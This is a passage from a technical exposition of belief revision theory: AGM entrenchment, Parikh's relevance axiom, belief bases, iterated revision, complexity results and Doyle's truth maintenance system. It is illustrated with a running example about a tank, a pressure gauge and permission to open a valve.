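- **Dominance**: if *y* follows from *x*, then *x* ≤ *y*. The system can't give up *y* while keeping *x*, so *x* cannot be the firmer of the two.
- **Conjunctiveness**: *x* ≤ (*x* ∧ *y*) or *y* ≤ (*x* ∧ *y*). To give up "*x* and *y*", the system has to give up at least one of them, so the conjunction is as firm as its weaker part.
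- **Minimality**: if *K* is consistent, then *x* ∉ *K* exactly if *x* ≤ *y* for every *y*. Sentences that the system does not believe are at the bottom.
- **Maximality**: if *y* ≤ *x* for every *y*, then *x* is a logical truth. Only logical truths are at the top.

The ordering therefore ranks any two sentences against each other, possibly as equals. This is a lot to require of a designer, who has to rank even pairs that nobody has compared, such as a sentence about a pump's service date and one about a gauge's serial number.

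The ordering determines a contraction. When the system gives up a belief *x* that is not a logical truth, it keeps a belief *y* exactly if *x* < (*x* ∨ *y*). Since "*x* or *y*" is logically equivalent to "if *x* is false, *y* is true", the system keeps *y* exactly if it holds that conditional more firmly than it holds *x*.

A simpler rule would keep *y* whenever *x* < *y*. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied this operation, called severe withdrawal. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, contracting by at least one of them also removes the other. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* illustrates the problem with a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief without losing the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them.

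Contraction by the disjunction rule coincides exactly with transitively relational partial meet contraction. This is partial meet contraction in which the selection function always picks the best remainders according to one transitive ranking, so that its choices for different contractions fit together. These contractions meet the six basic postulates and two supplementary ones:

- **Conjunctive overlap**: (*K* ÷ *x*) ∩ (*K* ÷ *y*) ⊆ *K* ÷ (*x* ∧ *y*). A belief that survives giving up *x* and also survives giving up *y* survives giving up "*x* and *y*".
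- **Conjunctive inclusion**: if *x* ∉ *K* ÷ (*x* ∧ *y*), then *K* ÷ (*x* ∧ *y*) ⊆ *K* ÷ *x*. If giving up the conjunction costs the system *x*, it also costs everything that giving up *x* alone would have cost.

Conjunctive overlap corresponds to superexpansion, and conjunctive inclusion to subexpansion, through the Levi identity. A designer who supplies a proper entrenchment ordering therefore gets a revision operation that satisfies all eight revision postulates.

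Under some orderings, the system still keeps *v* after giving up *p*. Suppose a designer ranks *v* above *p* because claims about the valve matter more to safety than claims about the pressure. Since "*p* or *v*" follows from *v*, dominance puts it at least as high as *v*, and therefore above *p*. The system then keeps *v* when it gives up *p*, which is the error the ranking was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the designer has to make sure the system holds "the valve may be opened even if the pressure is not 40" no more firmly than *p*.

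Adam Grove represented the same class of operations geometrically. Each point on a surface stands for a complete description of a possible state of the world. A circle in the middle contains the points where all the system's present beliefs are true, and each larger circle around it adds less plausible points. To revise by *x*, the system finds the smallest circle that contains a point where *x* is true, then believes whatever is true at all the *x*-points in that circle. After the inspector's report, the system keeps *v* if the valve may be opened at all the most plausible points where the pressure is not 40.

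### An operation that forgets everything

Under one very crude policy, a system adds any new claim that is consistent with its beliefs. If the claim conflicts with them, the system discards all its old beliefs and keeps only the new claim and its consequences. Parikh calls this the trivial update and points out that it meets the six basic postulates. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, add that it meets all eight.

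The trivial update is the same operation as full meet revision. In Grove's picture, it treats every point outside the central circle as equally far away. An auditor who tested only against the postulates would pass a system that used this update, even though a single conflicting gauge reading would erase everything the system knew about the rest of the plant.

Recovery doesn't rule this out, although it limits what the system loses in a contraction. It protects a belief such as *s* only by keeping the conditional "if *p*, then *s*". Once the system accepts ¬*p*, that conditional is true whether or not *s* is, so it no longer helps to get *s* back. Inclusion and vacuity don't rule this out either, because inclusion sets only an upper limit on what the system believes, and vacuity applies only when the new claim doesn't conflict with existing beliefs.

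The postulates allow other strange revisions besides the trivial update. *On the degeneracy of the full AGM-theory of theory-revision* (Tennant, 2006) gives a general method for producing bizarre revisions that meet both the basic and the supplementary postulates. Aravanis and colleagues give a simple case in which a system believes two unrelated claims, *a* and *b*, learns that *a* is false, and concludes that *b* is false too. In the example from *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision*, news about a soccer team may change what someone believes about how penguins breed.

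*Iterated belief revision* (2025) makes a different criticism, that postulates constrain a revision method, but applications also need the method to have certain abilities. For example, if a system may have to treat two conditions as equally credible, its method must be able to bring it into that state. The paper shows that methods differ in their abilities.

### Parikh's relevance condition

Parikh's reply to the trivial update is to require that revision leave unrelated beliefs alone. His condition, axiom P, applies when the system's beliefs divide into parts that share no vocabulary. Suppose *K* = Cn(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* have no basic sentences in common, and a new claim *z* uses only the vocabulary of *x*. Then

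*K* \* *z* = (Cn(*x*) ∘ *z*) + *y*

where ∘ is a revision within the vocabulary of *x*. The system revises the part that concerns *z* and keeps the rest. If it believes *p* and *s* and learns ¬*p*, it must go on believing that someone serviced the pump in May. Parikh proved that every belief set has a unique finest division of this kind, so designers don't have to decide case by case which subjects are separate.

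The trivial update breaks this condition, and Parikh shows that it even makes the order of unrelated messages matter. Suppose a system believes *p* and *s*, and receives the messages *p* and ¬*s*. If *p* comes first, it changes nothing, and ¬*s* then removes *p*. If ¬*s* comes first, it removes *p*, but the later message restores it. Axiom P prevents the order from affecting the final beliefs in such cases.

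Parikh also constructed an operation that satisfies axiom P and the six basic postulates, and Aravanis and colleagues report a later proof that the axiom is consistent with all eight postulates. In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, Kourousias and Makinson show how to modify AGM operations to satisfy axiom P. The axiom is also useful in practice, because when a large set of beliefs divides into many small parts, a new claim usually affects only a few of them and the program can leave the rest untouched.

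Aravanis and colleagues distinguish two readings of the axiom. On the weak reading, how the system revises its beliefs about the tank may depend on its beliefs about unrelated matters, as long as the revision leaves those other beliefs unchanged. The strong reading forbids this dependence. An auditor has reason to prefer the strong reading, because it lets them predict how the system will revise its beliefs about the tank from those beliefs alone.

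Aravanis (2022), in *An Epistemological Study of Theory Change*, notes that axiom P applies only to beliefs that can be divided. A more serious problem, shown by the tank example, is that a conclusion can count as unrelated to its own reason under the axiom. *p* and r3 generate the same belief set as *p* and *v*, and *p* and *v* share no vocabulary. So when the system learns ¬*p*, the axiom requires it to keep *v*. In the full example, the system would also have to keep A and B, and therefore give up r1, the rule that a calibrated gauge showing 40 means a pressure of 40.

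Parikh wanted connections between beliefs to affect revision. If someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and learns that Susan is not beautiful, the belief about Barbara should not change. But if Barbara made her money as the agent for Susan, a model, the belief about Barbara might need adjusting. The rule "if Susan is beautiful, then Barbara is rich" cannot record that connection in a belief set that already contains both claims, because the rule follows from the claim about Barbara alone.

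A different choice of basic sentences can sometimes preserve the connection. Parikh gives the example of his children Vikram and Uma, who have gone to a movie together. If he treats "both are home or neither is" as a basic sentence, he keeps it when he learns that Uma is home, and concludes that Vikram is home too. Similarly, a designer could treat "the valve may be opened exactly if the pressure is 40" as a basic sentence alongside *p*. Axiom P would then preserve that sentence when the system learned ¬*p*, and the system would conclude that the valve may not be opened. The designer would have to know in advance which connections matter and state each one as "exactly if", which is stronger than the original r3.

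## Belief bases, repeated revision and changes in the world

Unlike a belief set, the finite list of entries in a store shows which beliefs the system learned and which it inferred. Sven Ove Hansson and others developed a theory of change for such lists, called belief bases, in which the system adds or removes entries and then draws its conclusions again from the updated list.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences. Then both learn that the party will not support the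 subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she won't.

AGM can reproduce this by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, but an auditor who read only their belief sets would find no difference between them. With belief bases, the difference is visible in the entries. In the tank example, too, the result depends on the entries. If the store contains *p* and r3, giving up *p* leaves r3 in the store, but *v* no longer follows. If the store contains *p* and *v*, then *v* stays when *p* is given up.

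The drawback is that wording now matters. *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* (Nebel, 1994) points out that two logically equivalent bases can give different results when revised. Suppose a program writes "the gauge is calibrated and shows 40" as one entry. If the system later has to give up the calibration claim, it loses the reading too, but it could keep the reading if the two claims were separate entries. This is a practical reason to put only one claim in each entry.

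### Four postulates for a finite store

In the formulas below, *S* is a belief base and *S* ÷ *x* is what remains after the system gives up *x*.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | If *x* ∉ Cn(∅), then *x* ∉ Cn(*S* ÷ *x*) | The remaining entries do not imply *x*, unless *x* is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | *S* ÷ *x* ⊆ *S* | The system adds no entries |
| Relevance | If *y* ∈ *S* and *y* ∉ *S* ÷ *x*, there is a set *S*′ with *S* ÷ *x* ⊆ *S*′ ⊆ *S* such that *x* ∉ Cn(*S*′) but *x* ∈ Cn(*S*′ ∪ {*y*}) | The system removes an entry only if that entry helps to imply *x* |
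| Uniformity | If exactly the same subsets of *S* imply *x* as imply *y*, then *S* ÷ *x* = *S* ÷ *y* | Two sentences with the same support in the store get the same treatment |

Hansson proved that an operation on a base satisfies these four postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction, which selects among remainders just as it does for a belief set.

Relevance limits losses better than recovery does. Suppose the store also contains *s*, "the pump was serviced in May". Adding *s* to other entries never makes them imply *p*, so the system may not drop *s* when it gives up *p*. Even full meet contraction, which removes almost everything from a belief set, keeps *s* in a base, because every remainder contains *s*.

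Uniformity requires more than treating logically equivalent sentences alike. In the tank store, any group of entries that implies *v* also implies *p*, so giving up *v* must have the same result as giving up "*p* and *v*", even though the two sentences are not logically equivalent.

### Kernels and the tank

Kernel contraction starts from the reasons for a belief. A kernel for *p* is a set of entries that implies *p* and has no smaller part that does. To give up *p*, the system has to break every kernel. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *Levi and Harper identities for non-prioritized belief base change*, set out the definition:

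1. Find all the kernels for *x*.
2. Apply an incision function, σ, which picks at least one entry from each kernel.
3. Remove exactly the entries that σ picked.

Suppose the store contains A, B, L, r1, r2 and r3, and the system has to give up *p*. There are two kernels: {A, B, r1}, the support from the gauge, and {L, r2}, the support from the operator's log. The rule r3 is in neither, since it leads away from *p*. (Assumption-based truth maintenance uses the same kind of object for contradictions and calls it a nogood.)

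A remainder lacks exactly one entry from each kernel. There are three choices of entry from the first kernel and two from the second, so there are six remainders.

| Entries removed | Entries kept | Are all the rules kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A and L | B, r1, r2, r3 | Yes |
| B and L | A, r1, r2, r3 | Yes |
| r1 and L | A, B, r2, r3 | No |
| A and r2 | B, L, r1, r3 | No |
| B and r2 | A, L, r1, r3 | No |
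| r1 and r2 | A, B, L, r3 | No |

If the designers protect the rules, only the first two remainders are possible. In each, the system gives up the log entry and either the calibration or the reading. If it has no reason to prefer one remainder, it keeps only the three rules they share. It then loses both the calibration and the reading, although dropping one of them would have been enough.

The system now loses the valve claim along with the pressure claim. *v* is not an entry, and the only entry that mentions it is r3, which applies only if the pressure is 40. None of the six remainders implies *v*, so whichever one the system selects, it stops believing that the valve may be opened.

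This works only if nobody has copied the conclusion into the store. If the agent had written "the valve may be opened" as a separate entry, that entry would not be in any kernel for *p*, and relevance would require the system to keep it. Agents often save their conclusions, as with the library's verdict in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, and a plain list of sentences doesn't record what those conclusions are based on.

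Protecting the rules can also leave errors in them uncorrected. Garapa and colleagues compare protected sentences to the integrity constraints of a database, which new data must respect. If r1 is wrong, perhaps because the certificate covers a different pressure range, the system will still attribute the conflict to the calibration or the reading. An auditor should therefore know which entries are protected and who decided to protect them.

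In the tank store the two kernels have no entry in common, and kernel contraction has exactly the same possible results as partial meet contraction. When kernels overlap, kernel contraction can remove too much. An example from Garapa and colleagues, adapted to pumps, has three entries: "pump 1 is running", "pump 1 or pump 2 is running" and "if pump 1 is running, pump 2 is running". The system has to give up "pump 2 is running". Both kernels contain the conditional, so removing it is enough. But an incision function may also remove "pump 1 is running", and the result violates relevance. Every partial meet contraction on a base is a kernel contraction, but this example shows that the reverse is false.

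Bases have another advantage when claims conflict. An inconsistent base still has distinct entries, whereas an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so a system can't recover its earlier beliefs from it. With a base, the system can add the new claim first and then remove whatever conflicts with it, which is called external revision. This suits a store that takes in claims before anyone has compared them.

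### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the postulate that adding a belief back restores everything lost with it. The best-known counterexample concerns Cleopatra. Someone reads in a book that she had a son and a daughter, then learns from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel, and so no longer believes that she had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept this without going back to believing in a son and a daughter, but recovery brings both beliefs back because it requires the reader to keep conditionals such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" when giving up the claim about a child.

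In a second, more troubling case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal, and then gives up both beliefs. If they later learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, recovery makes them believe again that he is a mass murderer.

*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that such counterexamples fail, but agrees that some of the insight behind them is worth keeping. One possible defence of recovery is that the friend's remark discredited the book as well as removing the claim about a child, so the reader should also have given up any conditional that rested only on the book. This is a fair point about Cleopatra, but it relies on knowing where each belief came from, which a belief set doesn't record.

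Recovery fails on a belief base. The *Encyclopedia* adapts an example from Levi in which the entries are "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads", where the second implies the first. To give up the toss, the system has to remove both. Adding the toss back does not restore heads, which is correct because a new toss might land tails. In the tank store, suppose the system gives up *p* by removing A and L, and another source then confirms that the pressure is 40. Then *v* follows again, because r3 was never removed. A does not return, nor should it, because a correct pressure value is no evidence that this gauge is calibrated.

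Many stores archive withdrawn entries, so they can restore A exactly as it was, but this doesn't make them satisfy recovery. Recovery is a rule about what a system should believe once it believes *x* again, whatever the reason. An archive only makes restoration possible, and a person or program still has to decide whether to restore. If the friend was wrong and the book is a biography, the system should reactivate the entries about the son and the daughter, but if an encyclopedia reports that Cleopatra had a child, those entries should stay in the archive. A program that reactivated old entries whenever their shared consequence was believed again would also restore the belief that George committed murders.

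### The second revision and the third

The AGM postulates constrain a single revision. They barely constrain the ranking that the system will use for the next one, yet a working store may change thousands of times. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore proposed four more postulates. They first stated them in 1994 for belief sets without an ordering, but that version conflicted with AGM. Their 1997 version, for belief states, removed the conflict. A belief state consists of the system's beliefs and the ordering that guides its revisions. In these formulas, *K* stands for a belief state, and the equals sign compares only the resulting beliefs.

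| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If *x* follows from *y*, then (*K* \* *x*) \* *y* = *K* \* *y* | A later, more specific claim makes the earlier one redundant |
| DP2 | If ¬*x* follows from *y*, then (*K* \* *x*) \* *y* = *K* \* *y* | A later claim that contradicts the earlier one cancels all its effects |
| DP3 | If *K* \* *y* implies *x*, so does (*K* \* *x*) \* *y* | If *y* alone would lead to belief in *x*, learning *x* first does not prevent this |
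| DP4 | If *K* \* *y* does not imply ¬*x*, neither does (*K* \* *x*) \* *y* | If *y* alone would not lead to rejecting *x*, learning *x* first does not change this |

DP2 has a simple counterexample. Suppose a system that knows nothing about the gauge or the pump accepts, as a single claim, a report that the gauge is calibrated and the pump was serviced. A technician then finds that the gauge is not calibrated. This contradicts the report as a whole, so DP2 requires the system to believe exactly what it would have believed if the report had never arrived. The system therefore loses its belief that the pump was serviced, although the technician gave no reason to doubt it.

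The gauge and the pump are separate subjects, so Parikh's axiom P requires the opposite here, and no system can satisfy both. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* also finds that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates conflict with axiom P. Some researchers drop DP2. Daniel Lehmann's ranked revision satisfies the other three postulates but not DP2, as Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues note in *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change*.

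An obvious remedy is to split the report into two claims. Whether this helps depends on how the system reorders possible situations after each message. Suppose it first accepts that the gauge is calibrated and then that the pump was serviced. Schwind and colleagues describe three policies that satisfy all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates:

- **Natural revision** moves only the most plausible situations that fit the new claim to the top, and leaves the rest of the order alone.
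- **Lexicographic revision** moves every situation that fits the new claim above every situation that doesn't.
- **Restrained revision** moves the most plausible fitting situations to the top, and otherwise uses the new claim only to break ties.

The system then receives one more message. The table gives the result for two different messages.

| Policy | If it learns that the gauge is not calibrated | If it learns instead that the two claims cannot both be true |
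|---|---|---|
| Natural | It has no belief about the pump | It keeps the calibration and gives up the servicing |
| Lexicographic | It still believes the pump was serviced | It keeps the servicing and gives up the calibration |
| Restrained | It still believes the pump was serviced | It keeps the calibration and gives up the servicing |

The middle column shows a fault that Jin and Thielscher found in the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*. Together, the postulates allow a system to discard everything it has recently learned as soon as one new fact contradicts some belief. They add a postulate of independence to prevent this and prove it compatible with the others. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), which introduces the restrained policy, likewise excludes natural revision from its class of admissible operations.

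The last column raises the question of whether a claim deserves more trust because it is newer, which independence doesn't settle. Newer sensor readings often do deserve more trust. But under the lexicographic policy, anyone who gets a false claim accepted also gives it an advantage over older claims in the next conflict.

Before the final message, systems with these three policies have the same beliefs, that the gauge is calibrated and that the pump was serviced. An auditor who read only the entries could not predict which one each system would give up. The store therefore has to include the ordering too, with its own history. The *Encyclopedia* describes operations that raise or lower a sentence in the ordering without changing any belief. Someone could use one to make a safety rule the first belief the system gives up in the next conflict, and comparing the entries before and after would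 show no difference.

Storing the entrenchment ordering is practical if designers rank only the entries in the belief store. According to Nebel, specifying the ordering directly requires ranking 2ⁿ sentences for *n* basic ones, which is more than 10³⁰ sentences when *n* is 100. He shows that any ranking of the entries, even a careless one, determines a proper entrenchment ordering over the whole language. A store of a hundred entries therefore needs only a hundred ranks, which an auditor can read.

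### When the world has changed

So far we have assumed that the world does not change while the system learns about it. But a pressure reading can also become out of date, and the logic is then different. In the *Encyclopedia*'s example, someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she hears that somebody has since put a book on the table, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. She accepts the sentence "there is a book on the table" in both cases, but the first is a revision and the second is an update.

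Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence. The original belief becomes "at time 1, either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both". A revision adds "at time 1, a book is on the table", which rules out the magazine at time 1. An update adds "at time 2, a book is on the table", which leaves open whether the book or the magazine was there at time 1.

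A designer who uses dated sentences also has to decide how long each claim continues to hold. "The pressure was 40 on Monday" implies nothing about Tuesday without a rule that pressure stays the same for some period. Researchers have not agreed on a general standard for updates. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten update operations with Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update and found that most of the operations violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

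An overseer also needs the date when the entry went into the store. Suppose an entry made on Monday gives the pressure as 40, the agent opens the valve on Tuesday, and a new entry on Wednesday gives the pressure as 60. If the new entry is about Wednesday, the entries can both be true. If it is about Monday, it corrects the old entry, and the agent opened the valve on a false belief. The overseer needs the dates when the claims held to distinguish these cases. But if the store keeps only those dates, after the correction it gives Monday's pressure as 60, and the agent appears to have ignored this when it opened the valve. The recording date shows that the correction did not arrive until Wednesday.

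A fault can be recorded long after it began. If the gauge fails a calibration check on Friday, the fault may have begun at any time since the last successful check, so every reading since then becomes doubtful. The new entry should give Friday as its recording date and leave the fault's start date open.

### What revision costs to compute

The number of remainders can grow quickly. When kernels share no entries, it is the product of their sizes, so ten such kernels of three entries each give 59,049 remainders. In Nebel's example, a store of paired entries receives the message that exactly one entry in each pair is true. With 20 pairs, there are over a million ways to keep as much as possible.

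A program may not need to list them all, but it still has to check whether sentences can be true together. This problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, although programs called SAT solvers handle many large cases quickly. *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) showed that many revision operations are harder still.

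Pfandler, Rümmele and colleagues state in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Belief Revision* that, for Satoh's operator, deciding whether a sentence follows from the revised beliefs is Π₂ᵖ-complete, even if the sentence is as simple as "the valve is open". No known method for such problems would be fast in the worst case, even with a SAT solver that returned every answer instantly. Nebel gives the same classification for the natural way of revising a ranked store, in which the system keeps as many high-priority entries as it can.

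An auditor may also want to know what a system would believe after a series of messages. In *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, Eiter and Gottlob (1993) found that answering this question is also Π₂ᵖ-complete, and harder still if the question may contain negated "what if" statements.

Some methods need less computation, but the simplest of them discards more. Nebel's cut revision goes down the priority levels until it reaches the one where the contradiction appears, then drops that level and everything below it. A program can find that level by binary search, which takes about ten consistency checks for a thousand levels. The method also satisfies all eight AGM postulates. But suppose the tank store ranks the rules first, then A and B, then L, and the pump's service record last. When the system accepts that the pressure is not 40, cut revision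 deletes the service record along with the entries about pressure. Linear revision, which Nebel also describes, skips a conflicting level and goes on to the next, so it would keep the service record, but it needs up to one check per level.

Schwind and colleagues avoid the hardest cases by storing the belief state as a ranked list of formulas that together cover every possible situation. To revise it, the system finds the first formula consistent with the new claim. For any operation that meets the AGM postulates, the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Each revision at most doubles the length of the list, and in their tests with SAT solvers, repeated revision was feasible for bases of significant size.

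The form of the entries also affects how long revision takes. The tank's rules are all Horn clauses, which have at most one conclusion and no "or" in it, and programs can quickly check such clauses for consistency. According to Pfandler and colleagues, revising a store of Horn clauses with Satoh's operator is easy if the new claim is short, but not in general. They also found an algorithm whose running time depends mainly on how many basic sentences the store and the new claim share, provided that each is easy to check by itself. A report about one tank shares only a few basic sentences with the records of a whole plant, so exact revision may be feasible there, but revising with a message that concerns hundreds of entries could still take too long.

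## Justification-based truth maintenance

A belief base doesn't record what a saved conclusion depends on, so "the valve may be opened" can stay in the store after the system gives up *p*. Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system records the inference behind each conclusion. When something changes, a program uses these records to work out which conclusions still have support.

A truth maintenance system is part of a larger program that also contains a problem solver. The problem solver draws inferences and the truth maintenance system records them, so that the problem solver never has to repeat one (de Kleer, 1986, *An Assumption-Based TMS*). In an agent, the problem solver may be a language model.

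### Nodes and reasons

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a short formal definition of a justification-based truth maintenance system. The system stores reasons and nodes, which usually stand for claims. It labels a node IN if it currently believes the claim and OUT if it doesn't. A claim that is OUT isn't necessarily false, because *p* and not-*p* have separate nodes, and both are OUT when the system has no information about *p*.

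A reason, also called a support-list justification, has an in-list, an out-list and a conclusion. It is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. A node whose reason has two empty lists is a premise, since that reason is always valid. Without the inspector's report, the tank store looks like this:

| Conclusion | In-list | Out-list | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
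| A | – | – | Certificate |
| B | – | – | Telemetry |
| L | – | – | Operator's log |
| *p* | A, B | – | r1 |
| *p* | L | – | r2 |
| *v* | *p* | – | r3 |

The rules appear here only as links, so a designer who wants to be able to withdraw r1 must give it its own node and add that node to the in-list with A and B.

Now suppose the operator admits that the log entry was a guess, and later the telemetry turns out to be faulty too.

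| Event | A | B | L | *p* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | IN | IN | IN | IN | IN |
| Withdraw L | IN | IN | OUT | IN | IN |
| Withdraw B as well | IN | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT |

Withdrawing L leaves *p* IN because A and B still support it. Once B goes OUT, *p* has no valid reason left, so both *p* and *v* go OUT, even though *v* has its own node. A stays IN because the certificate is unaffected. If an engineer later repairs the telemetry and confirms the reading, *p* and *v* come back IN without any new inference, because the store kept their reasons.

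An overseer could also withdraw *p* directly. In Doyle's system, giving up a belief means deleting all the reasons for its node, so *p* and *v* would go OUT while A, B and L stayed IN. The system would then still rely on whichever source was wrong, so it is usually better to find and withdraw that source.

### Relabelling and circular support

Suppose somebody adds another reason for *p*, with *v* on its in-list: operators may open the valve only at a pressure of 40, so permission to open it shows that the pressure is 40. After L and B are gone, *p* and *v* would each have a valid reason if the other were IN. They could keep each other IN indefinitely with no evidence for either.

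Doyle's definition rules this out. Every IN node needs a chain of valid reasons in which each node comes after the nodes that support it, so no node can help to support itself. The relabelling procedure enforces the rule roughly as follows:

1. When someone adds or removes a reason, the program checks whether this affects the label of its conclusion. If *p* currently rests on A and B, withdrawing L changes nothing further.
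2. If the label may change, the program collects every node whose current support runs through that conclusion and erases all their labels.
3. It labels IN any of these nodes with a reason that is valid on the labels already settled, and OUT any node whose reasons have all failed. Each new label may settle others, so it repeats this step until nothing changes.
4. The nodes that remain are in loops, or depend on nodes that are. Nodes that could be IN only by supporting each other go OUT. Loops that pass through an out-list may require the program to guess a label and try again if the guess fails.

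When B is removed, the program erases the labels of *p* and *v*. The only reason left for each depends on the other, so both go OUT. A program that changed labels one at a time, without erasing them first, would find a valid reason for each and leave both IN.

### Defaults and loops

So far every out-list has been empty. A non-empty out-list lets the system believe something by default. A cautious designer might replace r3 with a reason for *v* that has *p* on its in-list and "an alarm is recorded" on its out-list. With no alarm recorded, *v* is IN. When somebody records an alarm, *v* goes OUT, although the pressure is still 40 and nobody has withdrawn anything. If the alarm turns out to be a test and the operator withdraws it, *v* is IN again. The designer must delete the old r3, because otherwise *v* would still have a valid reason during an alarm.

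This kind of reasoning is called non-monotonic because new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. It also means that a set of reasons may no longer determine the labels.

Suppose the plant has two pumps, and the store contains the defaults "pump 1 is on duty unless pump 2 is on duty" and "pump 2 is on duty unless pump 1 is on duty". Two labellings are acceptable, each with one pump IN and the other OUT. Doyle designed his program to approximate the labelling closest to the current one, because finding the exact closest takes too long. Two copies of the system with identical reasons but different histories can therefore hold different beliefs, and an auditor who reads only the reasons can't tell which pump each copy has labelled IN.

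Other loops have no acceptable labelling. Suppose the designer keeps the alarm default and adds a rule that permission to open the valve triggers an alarm. If the alarm is OUT, then *v* is IN, which puts the alarm IN. If the alarm is IN, then *v* is OUT, so the alarm loses its only reason and must be OUT. A program that kept applying the rules would switch the two labels back and forth forever.

In 1990 Charles Elkan proved that deciding whether a set of such reasons has any acceptable labelling is NP-complete, as is checking a belief base for consistency. The difficulty comes from loops that pass through an out-list. Without such loops, the program can label the nodes in layers, and only one labelling is possible.

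Some designers therefore restrict the reasons they allow. In *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex*, Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues (2026) adapt Doyle's system to the shared memory of an organization, where claims rest on statements from emails, reports and conversations. They exclude defaults among claims and reject any new reason that would create a loop. A single pass then finds the only possible labelling, whatever order the evidence arrived in. However, the system can't conclude anything from the absence of a statement. To rely on "no competing bid has been submitted", it needs a statement that none has been. A tank store built this way would need an entry that no alarm is sounding, and something would have to withdraw that entry when an alarm sounded.

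### After a contradiction

The labelling rules don't detect conflicts, because the program attaches no meaning to its nodes. It can label both *p* and not-*p* IN. Doyle complains that many descriptions wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent. The problem solver has to declare what counts as a contradiction by adding a special node for it. In the tank store, this node would have a reason with *p* and not-*p* on its in-list.

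When the inspector's report I arrives, not-*p* goes IN by r4, and the contradiction node goes IN too. This starts a second program, the dependency-directed backtracker, which follows the reasons behind the contradiction back to the assumptions they rest on. Assumptions are nodes that are IN only because something on an out-list is OUT. The backtracker picks one assumption and adds a new reason that puts a node on that assumption's out-list IN, which makes the assumption go OUT.

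The backtracker never deletes a reason or a premise. If the store records A, B, L and I as premises, the backtracker finds no assumption to defeat and leaves the contradiction IN. To give the backtracker assumptions it can defeat, the designer has to enter each claim as a default, such as "A, unless A is discredited".

Suppose the designer has done this, and *p* currently rests on A and B. The backtracker might pick A. It then gives "A is discredited" a reason with B and I on the in-list, because if the gauge shows 40 and the inspector is right, the gauge can't be calibrated. A goes OUT, but *p* stays IN through L, so the contradiction remains. On a second run the backtracker might pick L, with only I on the in-list. Now *p* and *v* go OUT, and the system keeps the gauge reading and the inspector's report. The procedure ignores how reliable each source is, so the backtracker could also have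 picked I at the start. That would have removed the contradiction in a single step and left the system believing that the valve may be opened.

Because the backtracker works by adding reasons, its decisions are easy to undo. If the inspector withdraws the report, "A is discredited" and "L is discredited" lose their support, and A and L return automatically.

The same mechanism gives the right results for the example of Cleopatra's children. The reader's belief that she had a son has "the book reports a son" on its in-list and "the book is a novel" on its out-list. The belief therefore becomes IN again if the reader learns that the friend was wrong to call the book a novel, but not if an encyclopedia reports only that she had a child.

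Doyle's system keeps only one labelling at a time, so it has to relabel the store to compare what follows from the gauge with what follows from the log. De Kleer's assumption-based system avoids this relabelling.

### Must a belief go when its reasons go?

Philosophers call Doyle's approach a foundations theory, meaning that each belief must be basic or have a non-circular argument from basic beliefs. In a coherence theory, a belief may stay as long as it fits with the others, wherever it came from, and a change of belief should preserve as much as possible. Doyle takes AGM as the main formal example of a coherence theory. Gilbert Harman argued against foundations theories in 1986, and Gärdenfors compared the two approaches in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990) and favoured coherence.

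Harman gives the example of Karen, who takes an aptitude test and comes to believe from the report that she has a talent for science and music. She later hears that the report described somebody else's results. By then she may have forgotten that the report was her only evidence. People in this position often keep the belief, and Harman thinks it would be unreasonable to expect them to remember their reasons for everything they believe. But he also thinks they should drop a belief once they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

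Doyle sorts the objections of Harman and Gärdenfors into four:

- The theory is psychologically unrealistic, because people rarely remember their reasons.
- It is not conservative enough, because it discards beliefs that a person could have kept.
- It is uneconomical, because storing and checking all the reasons costs too much.
- It is superfluous, because the entrenchment ordering already contains whatever information about reasons a revision needs.

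The first objection is about people, and a designer can build a store that records more than a person would remember. Doyle answers the objection about conservatism by saying that his system is also designed to change as little as possible. It keeps a belief while any independent reason for it remains, and when several labellings are acceptable, it searches for one close to the current one.

Doyle answers the last two objections together. An entrenchment ordering can encode that *v* depends on *p*, by ranking "*p* or *v*" no higher than *p*, but the ordering has to change whenever somebody adds or removes a reason. Doyle argues that an ordering from which one could recover the reasons takes at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves. He concludes that recording reasons is the most direct way to build a system that revises its beliefs conservatively.

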